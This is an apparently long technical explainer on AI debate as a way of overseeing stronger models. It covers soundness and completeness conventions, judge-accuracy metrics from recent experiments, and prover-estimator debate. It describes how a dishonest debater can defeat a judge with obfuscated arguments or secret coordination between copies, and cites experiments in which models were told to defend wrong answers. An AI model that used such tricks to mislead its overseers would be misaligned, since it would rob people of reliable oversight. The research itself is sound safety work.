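Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, its page in the Lean package index Reservoir, this version covers only the correctness of the protocol and counts only the questions each party asks the oracle, not the party's other computing time. Some constants differ from those in the paper, and they advise readers in doubt to trust the formal ones. The computer check makes a mistake in the bounds very unlikely, but it doesn't test whether real models play the honest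 strategies.

### Floors, ceilings and error conventions

Other papers express the same two guarantees differently. Chen and colleagues define an argument system using a "correctness error" instead of completeness. This is the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from an honest prover, so a completeness of 3/5 would be a correctness error of 2/5. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions one language model about its answer. It calls a review (δ, γ)-certified if the review accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ, so smaller values of both δ and γ are better.

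| Way of stating Theorem 6.2 | True claims | False claims | Good values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness c and soundness s | c = 3/5 | s = 2/5 | c high, s low |
| Completeness error and soundness error | 1 − c = 2/5 | s = 2/5 | both low |
| (δ, γ), as in Zhang and colleagues | γ = 2/5 | δ = 2/5 | both low |
| Honest debater's chance of winning | Alice, at least 3/5 | Bob, at least 3/5 | both high |

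Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose symmetric error bounds, but the definition doesn't require them. A lenient protocol might have completeness c = 0.95 and soundness s = 0.45, and a strict one c = 0.6 and s = 0.05. A reader who assumes that a higher soundness value is better will prefer the lenient protocol on both counts. But if the protocols were used to decide whether programs are safe to run, the lenient one could approve up to 45% of unsafe programs, compared with 5% for the strict one. The strict one could block up to 40% of safe programs, compared with 5% for the lenient one. Which protocol is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

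In a debate, the wording of the claim also determines which figure gives a particular error. Suppose a protocol has c = 0.95 and s = 0.3 for the claim "this program is safe". If the claim becomes "this program is dangerous" and the debaters swap roles, the same debates have c = 0.7 and s = 0.05. The chance of letting a dangerous program through is at most 0.3 under either wording, but that bound is s for the first claim and 1 − c for the second.

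### Judges who ignore the debate

A judge who ignores the debate can match either the completeness or the soundness in Theorem 6.2, but not both. Accepting every claim gives perfect completeness, c = 1, but no soundness, since s = 1 too. Rejecting every claim gives s = 0 and c = 0. Accepting at random with probability 3/5 matches the theorem's completeness, and accepting with probability 2/5 matches its soundness. A judge who ignores the debate has the same chance of accepting true and false claims, so only the gap between c and s shows that a verdict gives information about whether the claim is true.

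Training can push a real judge towards rejecting everything or accepting everything. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with no length limit, the judge came close to rejecting everything, which would look excellent to someone who counted only accepted errors. Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more wrong answers.

A protocol can also work with perfect completeness and very poor soundness. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking one of its requirements at random. If there are 20 requirements and the organiser reads them correctly, a schedule without conflicts always passes, so c = 1. A schedule that violates a single requirement fails only 1 time in 20, so s = 0.95. The check is still useful because repeating it lowers s, but you can't infer the 0.95 from the completeness.

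### The share of accepted claims that are false

Suppose a judge exactly meets the bounds in Theorem 6.2 and hears 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. It accepts 60 of the true claims and 360 of the 900 false ones. Only 60 of the 420 accepted claims, or about 14%, are true. A reader who took s = 2/5 for the share of accepted claims that are false would expect 60% to be true.

| True claims among 1,000 | Accepted and true | Accepted and false | Share of accepted claims that are true |
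|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 900 | 540 | 40 | 93% |

The mistaken reading gives the right answer when half of the claims are true, as is usual in test sets. In general, acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by c/s, which is 1.5 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 6, so a 1 in 10 chance of being true becomes 1 in 7. Since c is a lower bound and s is an upper bound, the shares in the table are the lowest possible, provided that the debater on the correct side plays honestly.

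The share of true claims also depends on how often the model making the claims is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a model chose which of two answers to defend, and it chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text it could read, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions that involved images. As questions get harder, the share falls, and an accepted answer is less likely to be true even if c and s stay the same.

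Zhang and colleagues contrast soundness with a different average, the error rate on the questions a system is confident enough to answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. When they kept only the verdicts in which human judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. A reader can use this result to decide how far to trust a confident judge on questions of that kind.

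### What judge accuracy averages over

Most debate experiments report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth. On a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy is the average of how often the judge accepts true claims and how often it rejects false ones. A lenient judge that accepts 99% of true claims and 19% of false ones is 90% accurate. A strict judge that accepts 81% of true claims and 1% of false ones is also 90% accurate, but the lenient judge accepts 19 times as many false claims.

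Metrics that improve on accuracy still do not separate the lenient judge from the strict one. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages a score for correct answers and a score for incorrect ones, because accuracy would reward a judge who always gives the same verdict. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts track the truth and is less distorted than accuracy when one class is much larger. Both metrics are sensible choices, but they treat the two kinds of error alike. On a balanced set, both judges score about 0.90 on macro-F1 and 0.81 on the correlation.

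The best-known accuracy figures come from Khan and colleagues, who tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not see. Two copies of a model that could read the story argued over three rounds, one for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one, and a tool verified their quotations. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, and model judges 76%. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, the wrong one in half of the cases, while the judge asks it questions, humans scored 78% and models 54%. Without any help, humans scored 60% and models 48%.

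The 88% accuracy does not imply "soundness 0.12". Since the judge picks one of two answers, a reader can treat "the answer listed first is correct" as the claim. A judge that favours the first answer could then accept 98% of true claims and 22% of false ones and still score 88%. Khan and colleagues found strong biases in their model judges and had them judge each debate in both orders. This evens out a preference for one position in the average, but the preference can still affect any single verdict.

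The 12% error rate also includes many errors that a soundness bound would exclude. Human judges most often erred because the debater with the correct answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Soundness in a debate assumes that this debater plays the honest strategy, so a wrong verdict caused by its bad play is not evidence about s.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with nine tasks, 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the sides. Debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. The versions in which the model chose its own side are more useful for separating the two kinds of error, because the researchers plotted accuracy separately for right and wrong choices.

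In open consultancy, where one model picks an answer and argues for it, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. This is close to c = s, where the verdict gives almost no information about whether the answer is right. Accuracy was still fairly high, since a judge who always agreed would have scored 88%, 84% and 71% on the three kinds of task. In open debate, where a second model argues against the choice, judges accepted somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. Open consultancy nevertheless had higher accuracy on the questions about a text, so ranking the two methods by accuracy alone would have favored the one that was worse at catching errors.

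Readers can calculate both error rates from the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues on programming and logic tasks. In these experiments, a proposer offers a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Elasky and colleagues report false acceptances as a share of all verdicts, which is 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the proposer was wrong on only 37.5% of the problems, so the judge accepted 22% of the wrong answers (8.3/37.5). The table shows the same conversion for all five pairs of models.

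| Debater and judge | Task | Judge accuracy | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Correct answers the judge rejected | Wrong answers the critic endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 91.7% | 22% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 87.9% | 33% | 5% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.1% | 42% | 5% | 53% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 80.7% | 47% | 1% | 51% |
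| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 77.6% | 43% | 11% | 37% |

Several of these rates are above 2/5, but that does not conflict with Theorem 6.2, because the theorem's honest Bob objects whenever Alice's figures are wrong, while the Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong answers it saw. The low rates at which correct answers were rejected are not evidence of good completeness either, because Definition 4.1 requires Alice to win against a Bob who attacks her true claim in any way he can, and a critic that is free to agree usually doesn't attack.

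Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the more harmful error in training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. On the three pairs where debate helped, it reduced false acceptances, as a share of all verdicts, by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with a proposer arguing alone. Rejections of correct answers changed by less than 3 points.

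A test also averages over only the opponents it included, often just one. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they made debaters more persuasive and fell as they made consultants more persuasive. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs without a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily even though the judge did not change, so its accuracy before training would not have shown how reliable it was afterwards.

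*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study with human judges, reports its results in yet another way, as accuracy before and after judging. It recruited 507 people across five experiments. In the main one, each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who heard from a single advocate went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results for model judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

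Carro and colleagues separate judges who began with a correct general belief about the topic from those who began with a mistaken one. This is a good way to test whether debate changes minds, but it doesn't give the acceptance rate for true claims or for false ones. The 57.6% is close to 3/5 only by coincidence.

Completeness and soundness require a fact about which claims are true, and some experiments have no such fact from which to calculate error rates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, so nobody can calculate judge accuracy. The experiment could still show that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, and that the debater who speaks second has an advantage.

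An experiment can still show that a claimed soundness error s is wrong, if a false claim gets past the judge more often than s while the opponent plays the honest strategy. Such a test is most informative when somebody tries hard to cheat. In two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to defend wrong answers, and a second model acting as verifier rejected most of these defences. This is encouraging, but only for the ways of cheating they tried.

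### Which cheats the bound covers

Two protocols with the same s can offer different protection, because statistical soundness covers cheating provers with unlimited computing power, while computational soundness covers only those that run in polynomial time. With computational soundness, a cheating prover's chance of success may also depend on how long it runs.

Computational soundness usually rests on cryptography. The prover sends a short fingerprint, say 256 bits, of the record of its work instead of the record itself, and later reveals the entries the verifier asks for. There are more possible records than fingerprints, so some records must share one. A cheating prover who found two such records could commit to one and answer from the other. The obvious search for a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, more than any real computer could make, but a prover with unlimited time would succeed.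 The same protocol can therefore have a tiny soundness error against efficient cheating provers and one close to 1 against unlimited ones.

In exchange, the verifier does less work. Chen and colleagues prove both kinds of result for tasks whose outcome survives a few wrong human answers. In their statistically sound protocol for the general case, the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation, and the number of oracle questions grows with the number of layers of judgements that build on earlier ones. Their computationally sound protocol takes a constant number of rounds, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of layers.

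Theorem 6.2 has statistical soundness, although the name "doubly-efficient debate" suggests otherwise. As in Definition 4.1, the time limits bind only the honest strategies.

An impossibility theorem is stronger if it rules out even protocols with weak soundness. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether a prover can convince a verifier without revealing confidential data such as medical records. They prove that for some tasks no single-prover protocol can do this, even if it only has to be sound against polynomial-time cheating provers. The result therefore rules out statistically sound protocols too. They also construct a protocol that works if whoever answers the oracle queries signs each answer digitally. Computational soundness is a limitation of this protocol, because a cheating prover that could forge signatures could invent human judgements.

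Even unlimited computing power does not let a dishonest debater break the rules of the protocol, and Theorem 6.2 depends in particular on the rule that Alice's copies cannot secretly communicate. If they could, Alice could win with the plan that only 30% of reviewers would approve. She would state 0.3, which is true, so the judge would side with her if Bob stopped the debate. But once her copy knew the number that Bob's copy had contributed, it could choose its own so that the result always fell below 0.3, and the judge would accept the false claim every time. The Lean version avoids this by taking its random numbers from outside the debate.

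## Mistaking a condition for completeness for a condition for safety: prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced in June 2025, needs its stability condition only for completeness. They described the assumption as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". When an argument is unstable, an honest debater may get too little reward, but a dishonest one still gets almost none. In doubly-efficient debate, both soundness and completeness depend on the task being stable, so readers who know that protocol may attach the condition to soundness here too and wrongly conclude that unstable arguments let lies through.

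### Arguments with an error nobody can find

The protocol responds to a problem found in experiments with people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates on physics questions between human debaters, with a human judge. They wanted judges who reasoned carefully but were weak at physics, so they hired only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

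Barnes and Christiano changed the rules each time dishonest debaters found a new trick. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made both sides list explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others used a vague word early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them, until cross-examination stopped this. Since nobody can copy a human debater, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions.

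One trick, the obfuscated argument, survived every change. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making one in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it cannot imply F, and if A is false, the first claim fails. She then splits each claim in two, choosing new statements so that a true claim splits into two true ones and the false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds in all, she has 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.

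Alice doesn't know which claim is false, so her answers under cross-examination don't reveal it. Bob knows that F is false and that one of the claims must be wrong, but if he picks a claim at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used in cryptography, is a more concrete example. A fast test shows that it is composite, but finding its factors is far harder. In a tidied version of the example, Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. At least one of those claims is false, but if Bob could reliably name a false one, he could factor the number by repeating the process with different values of X. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about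 the physics debates, where the dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track resembled the honest ones.

The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any step could have made them fail. Two that Barnes and Christiano published each had about 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between near certainty and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. In both kinds of debate, the judge saw a complicated argument, one debater who trusted it and another who insisted it had a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checked was correct if the argument was honest and almost always correct if it was dishonest.

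A judge who rejects every argument of this kind never falls for an obfuscated one, so he keeps soundness, but he gives up completeness because he also rejects true conclusions that take many steps to establish. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that their conclusions survive a few flaws. Their experiments show that skilled people can build obfuscated arguments for the physics questions they tried, but not how often other experts would miss the error, because Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown the arguments to anyone else.

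### The protocol, round by round

In older forms of recursive debate, Bob has to name the subclaim that is wrong, which he cannot do with an obfuscated argument. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice chooses which one to examine. He doesn't argue for the opposite answer. The judge gives Alice a reward, which can be negative, and gives Bob the same amount with the opposite sign, rather than declaring a winner.

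1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The judge draws a yes or a no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims, under a fixed rule for combining them. The rule might be that the claim is true if all of the subclaims are, or if most of them are.
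4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can link them, for instance by saying that exactly one is false.
5. The judge works out how likely the current claim would be if Bob's new estimates were right, and compares this with his earlier estimate. If the new figure differs in the direction Alice named, she earns the difference times the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses.
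6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat at a higher stake.
7. Once the claim is simple enough, the judge decides directly whether it is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's last estimate was and whether she named the right direction. This round has the highest stake.

Suppose Alice obfuscates a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob rates each at 90%. Each estimate is wrong, since nine subclaims are true and one is false, but Alice can't gain from that. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of picking a true one and earning 0.1, and a 10% chance of picking the false one and losing 0.9, so her expected gain is zero. Saying "too high" does no better. Bob doesn't need to find the false subclaim as long as Alice can't tell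 his estimates from the truth.

### A floor and a ceiling for Alice's reward

The number ρ measures an argument's stability, much as K does in doubly-efficient debate. If Bob's estimate of each subclaim is off by at most a small amount, the resulting estimate of the main claim is off by at most ρ times that amount, so a small ρ means a robust argument.

Li and colleagues work out ρ for two common kinds of argument. In the first, a claim is true if most of the evidence supports it, and two-thirds of the evidence does. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to discredit 17 of the 66 to overturn the majority. By understating the probability of each study's finding by one percentage point, Bob can therefore shift the probability of the whole claim by at most about four points, so ρ is about 4. In the second kind, a claim is true only if every step holds. With 100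 steps, understating the probability of each by one point can shift the probability of the whole claim by up to 100 points, so ρ is 100.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, they used a stricter condition, under which errors had to shrink on the way up. If Bob believed each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with about 95%. The theorem now has a more lenient form that lets errors grow by the factor ρ and adjusts the stakes to match. If the last round has a stake of 1, each earlier stage has a stake ρ times smaller than the one after it. For d rounds of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

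- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim that her argument raises, and the argument is ρ-stable, then she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, with a limited amount of extra computing power, who holds her average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is an allowance for error that Bob can shrink by computing more.

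The conditions on Alice's argument appear only in the first part. These guarantees also contain no c or s, because they bound a reward and not the chance that a judge accepts a claim. With ρ = 4 and one round of splitting, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. Against a well-trained Bob, an Alice who is right on 60% of questions can earn at most 0.0375 + η, and one who is always wrong can earn at most η. These upper bounds hold for any decomposition she presents, stable or not.

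### A true argument with a hundred steps

Stability matters for completeness because Bob may lie too. Suppose Alice correctly answers yes and supports the answer with a chain of 100 true steps, all of which the argument needs. Bob rates each step at 99%. If he treats the steps as independent, he can rate the conclusion at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, without contradicting himself. If he instead treats them as dependent, and claims that exactly one is false but that he can't tell which, he can still rate each step at 99% while rating the conclusion at 0%.

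The table shows what an honest Alice earns if the judge sets the stakes for ρ = 4, so that the opening reward is worth 1/16, the consistency check 1/4 and the last round 1.

| Alice's true argument | Bob's rating of the conclusion | Bob's rating of each supporting piece | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either argument, honest Bob | 100% | 100% | 0.0625 |
| 66 of 99 studies, lying Bob | 0% | 74% | 0.258 |
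| 100 steps, Bob doubts each independently | 37% | 99% | 0.033 |
| 100 steps, Bob says exactly one is false | 0% | 99% | 0.010 |

In the studies example, Bob does worse by lying. To deny the conclusion consistently, he has to say that 17 of the 66 supporting studies are wrong, so he gives each a 74% probability of being sound. Whichever one Alice picks, the judge finds it sound, and Bob is penalized for a 26-point error at the highest stake. In the chain example, he has to be wrong by only one point on whichever step Alice picks. He saves the whole opening reward of 0.0625 and loses 0.01.

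The Bob in the last row says that there is one error among the steps and nobody knows where, which is what an honest Bob should say about an obfuscated argument. Here he is lying, but the protocol cannot distinguish the two situations any better than Barnes and Christiano's judges could. An unstable argument therefore makes the protocol lose a true answer, whereas the mistaken reading is that it helps a false answer through.

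The judge could set the stakes for ρ = 100 instead. Bob would then lose more by lying than he saves, but Alice's guaranteed reward would be only 1/10,000 of the final stake. Splitting the chain in half seven times doesn't help much either. Each split then has ρ = 2, and the guarantee is 1/256, so the protocol does no better than checking steps at random. The condition therefore affects how many debates are needed before honesty earns a visible reward, and less stable arguments need more.

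Many important arguments have the same structure as the chain, including mathematical proofs and programs that a single bug would break. The protocol's designers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Readers can also overcorrect and take "not for safety" to mean that the answers are reliable without stability. A further theorem shows that Alice is right on nearly all questions when both players reach equilibrium, but only if her arguments are stable. Without stability, the ceiling on a wrong Alice's reward still holds, so a developer can compare her average reward with 1/ρ^(d+1) and discard her answers if it falls well short. "Safe" here means that a wrong Alice scores lower than a right one would with a stable argument, so her answer to an unstable question may still be false.

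### Where safety does need independent evidence

The usual way to make an argument more stable is to replace one fragile piece of evidence with several and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that this works if the simplest claims in the argument have enough independent support, using an idea that von Neumann developed for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong one time in ten. A majority of eleven independent pieces is wrong about three times in 10,000. If all eleven come from the same flawed dataset, so that they are all right or wrong together, the majority is wrong as often as a single piece, one time in ten.

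The soundness theorem takes the rule for combining subclaims as given. If the rule is "believe the claim if most of the evidence supports it", the protocol discourages Alice from misreporting the evidence, but it does not prevent the rule from giving the wrong answer when the pieces of evidence share a flaw. Alice can then be right about every piece and still defend a false conclusion. Independence between the pieces therefore becomes a condition for safety once someone uses voting to get stability, even though stability itself is not one.

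Brown-Cohen and Irving raise this caveat themselves, asking whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, describes the danger as overconfidence in a claim because an AI offers many pieces of evidence that only look independent. AISI expects the problem to be worse with human judges, because many of them share the same persistent biases, which asking more people doesn't cancel out.

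AISI also points out that most real arguments have at least one unstable point, however much evidence supports them. Alice may have to spell out what a vague question means before she presents any evidence, for example, and a mistake there undermines everything after it. The theorems assume that these unstable parts are known to everyone, including Bob, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

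### Barnes, Pfau and Irving on what changed

Barnes commented under the announcement that the result should not much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments, which led to an exchange about this distinction. Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on AISI's safety case sketch, asked her to explain and offered two guesses. One was that she already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case he thought most other people who knew about the problem should still revise their views significantly. The other was that she doubted that the mere existence of a Bob with a small enough program was of practical use.

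Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from an obfuscated one. It never denied that a judge could be sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

They agree about the theorem but disagree about what people believed before it. Someone who thought that obfuscated arguments must let a liar win learns a lot, because the soundness result covers liars who use them and needs no stability condition. Someone who shared Barnes's view already expected that a protocol could be safe if it rejected long honest arguments, and the new protocol still rejects many of these. Pfau is probably right about most readers, since the 2020 post describes dishonest debaters with arguments that their opponents can't refute,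 which sounds like a failure of soundness. Barnes is right that the hard part of the 2020 problem remains.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, the problem may rarely arise in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought counterexamples to the latter were easy to find, such as translation from a language for which a model has no parallel texts, but she allowed that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, which would make some long and unstable honest arguments trustworthy. Prover-estimator debate does not attempt this.

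When another commenter asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument, Barnes answered that any structure in which errors accumulate is excluded, including a proof that needs every step. She was describing the stricter June 2025 condition, but the hundred-step chain shows that her point also applies to the less strict one. Irving added that Alice must also be able to answer her own subclaims. Otherwise a mathematician could meet the stability condition by rewriting any problem in an algebraic form that spreads the evidence widely, leaving Alice with subclaims she couldn't answer.

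Only experiments can settle how often real questions have stable arguments. Irving thought that later debate experiments had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and wanted them to test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether there is a statistically significant improvement on a baseline. Pfau suggested having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

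### Right on average, against a Bob who adapts

Soundness doesn't need stability, but one limit is that its ceiling on Alice's reward is an average over questions. Suppose ρ = 4, there is one round of splitting, and Alice answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and lies on the other ten. Her ceiling is 0.99/16 + η, or about 0.0619 + η, while full honesty guarantees her 0.0625. Unless η is below about 0.0006, the theorem doesn't show that the ten lies lower her reward. Bob can reduce η, but halving it takes about four times as much computation.

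The protocol's designers believed in 2025 that averaging was necessary, but in October 2026 Li and colleagues proved a question-by-question guarantee for the same class of stable problems.

The other limit is that the equilibrium is Stackelberg, meaning one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here Alice leads and Bob follows, so the strategy Bob needs to hold down her reward may depend on hers. This is a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, which would work whatever Alice did. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to some other move, but no move beats all the others.

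Bob's estimates only need to fool the particular Alice he faces, so he has to adapt to her. In the theorem, he is a program that can consult Alice's strategy at every step, which lets him tell which errors she would notice. He therefore also needs her abilities. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the theory assumes similar players with access to the same heuristics, and that the result won't hold if Alice is much stronger or very different. Unlike stability, this similarity is a condition for safety, and it is far less prominent in the announcement.

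A Bob who lags behind in training can make a failure look like success. If training leaves him stuck at an estimate of 0% for the true hundred-step conclusion, an honest Alice earns 0.01 against him. If she instead gives the wrong answer and agrees with all of his estimates, she earns the full opening reward of 0.0625, the amount a developer would expect from an honest Alice with a stable argument. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bob could do better by changing his estimate to 100%, and the dishonest Alice would then earn nothing. But comparing Alice's reward with the threshold is a valid test only if Bob is already close to his best response.

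The protocol's designers therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues argue that a game with dominant strategies is much easier to train. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

### A Bob that exists but that nobody can build this way

The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing how to construct him. The construction starts with a Bob who considers every answer equally likely. It then searches for a test within Alice's abilities that can tell his estimates from the true answers on average. If there is one, it adjusts the estimates in the direction the test indicates and searches again. The analysis of online gradient descent, a method of making repeated small corrections, shows that the number of adjustments is limited, however many questions there are. The finished Bob is a fairly small program that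 repeats the adjustments.

Each search, however, uses the true answers, which in general take exponential time to compute and would make the debate unnecessary. The construction therefore proves that a small Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, and the theorem leaves open whether training can find him. The 2018 theorem also leaves open whether a model can learn the strategy it proves to exist. AISI thinks the exponential time is probably unavoidable in general, and asks researchers either to prove this or to find natural assumptions under which a fast construction works. It also lists as an open problem that Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows with the length of the debate and the accuracy required.

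Neither fact makes soundness depend on stability. But they mean the announcement's claim of "safety" applies only to a game in which Bob has become good enough, and the proof can't show that he will.

### Training small models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, presented at an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. They describe this as the first full test of the protocol with learning agents. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

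Alice and Bob started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge in the last round. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. Guan and Hou updated Bob every iteration and Alice every fifth, following the advice that Bob should learn faster.

Neither model learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her model hardly changed during training. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one used 200 GB of memory and took four days for 120 iterations. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they should have supported, and Bob rated everything near 50% even though he had access to the passage.

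Guan and Hou trace these failures to four assumptions that their experiment violated. The last column compares each one with what the theorems need.

| Assumption in Guan and Hou | What they observed | Role in the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's estimates are well calibrated | Large swings and no steady improvement | Not assumed: soundness proves that a good enough Bob exists, and completeness allows Bob to lie |
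| Alice's decompositions are stable | Subclaims drifted away from the claims above them | Completeness, and the equilibrium result that depends on it |
| Each player responds well to the other | Alice's reward was near zero or negative, and her model barely changed | The equilibrium result |
| The judge is reliable in the last round | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness | Both guarantees |

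Guan and Hou list stability as an assumption behind both completeness and soundness, so the misreading appears in published work. They also measure stability by whether subclaims stay on topic. That is a more basic requirement, since an irrelevant subclaim breaks the rule for combining subclaims before the rule's sensitivity matters. To reflect stability, they had the judge check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. But similar models are likely to make the same mistakes when they repeat a check, and repeating it doesn't change how the main claim depends on its parts.

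The experiment's larger departure from the protocol is its treatment of Bob. In the protocol, Bob earns whatever Alice loses, and he may lie. Guan and Hou instead describe him as a trusted agent and trained him to match the judge's verdicts, using the Brier score, the squared gap between an estimate and the truth. Completeness needs stability because an adversarial Bob can hide a big lie in many small ones. A trusted Bob removes most of that danger, so the experiment can't show what happens when stability fails.

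Guan and Hou conclude that the failures come from a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not from small scale. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because Alice barely changed and so her behavior can't show where the game's incentives would lead her. They acknowledge that they used small models and shallow debates, that they did not measure obfuscation, and that their setup failed even without an adversary. The results do show that following the protocol's steps with a small model is not enough to make it learn. Guan and Hou sensibly propose making the final judgements consistent first, then training Bob separately until his estimates improve, and only then letting the two models compete.

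## Expecting repetition to remove every error: majority votes, single catches and the October 2026 protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not treat completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5 as a weak result, because the gap between them "as usual can be amplified" by repeating the protocol and taking the majority outcome. This works only if the rule for combining the verdicts suits the protocol's two errors and every run uses fresh randomness, conditions left implicit in "as usual". A reader who remembers only that repetition lowers error may choose a rule that rejects nearly every true claim or lets a liar win, or may treat a thousand runs that repeat the same mistake as independent evidence.

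### A unanimous vote and a majority vote

A protocol with c = 1, such as the game with the two balls, always accepts true claims. The verifier can run it k times and accept only if every run accepts. True claims are still always accepted, while a false claim is accepted only if the prover wins all k runs, which happens with probability at most sᵏ. With s = 1/2, the error bound is 1 in 1,024 after ten runs and about one in a million after twenty. The conference organiser who checks one requirement out of twenty has s = 0.95 and needs 90 runs to get below 1%.

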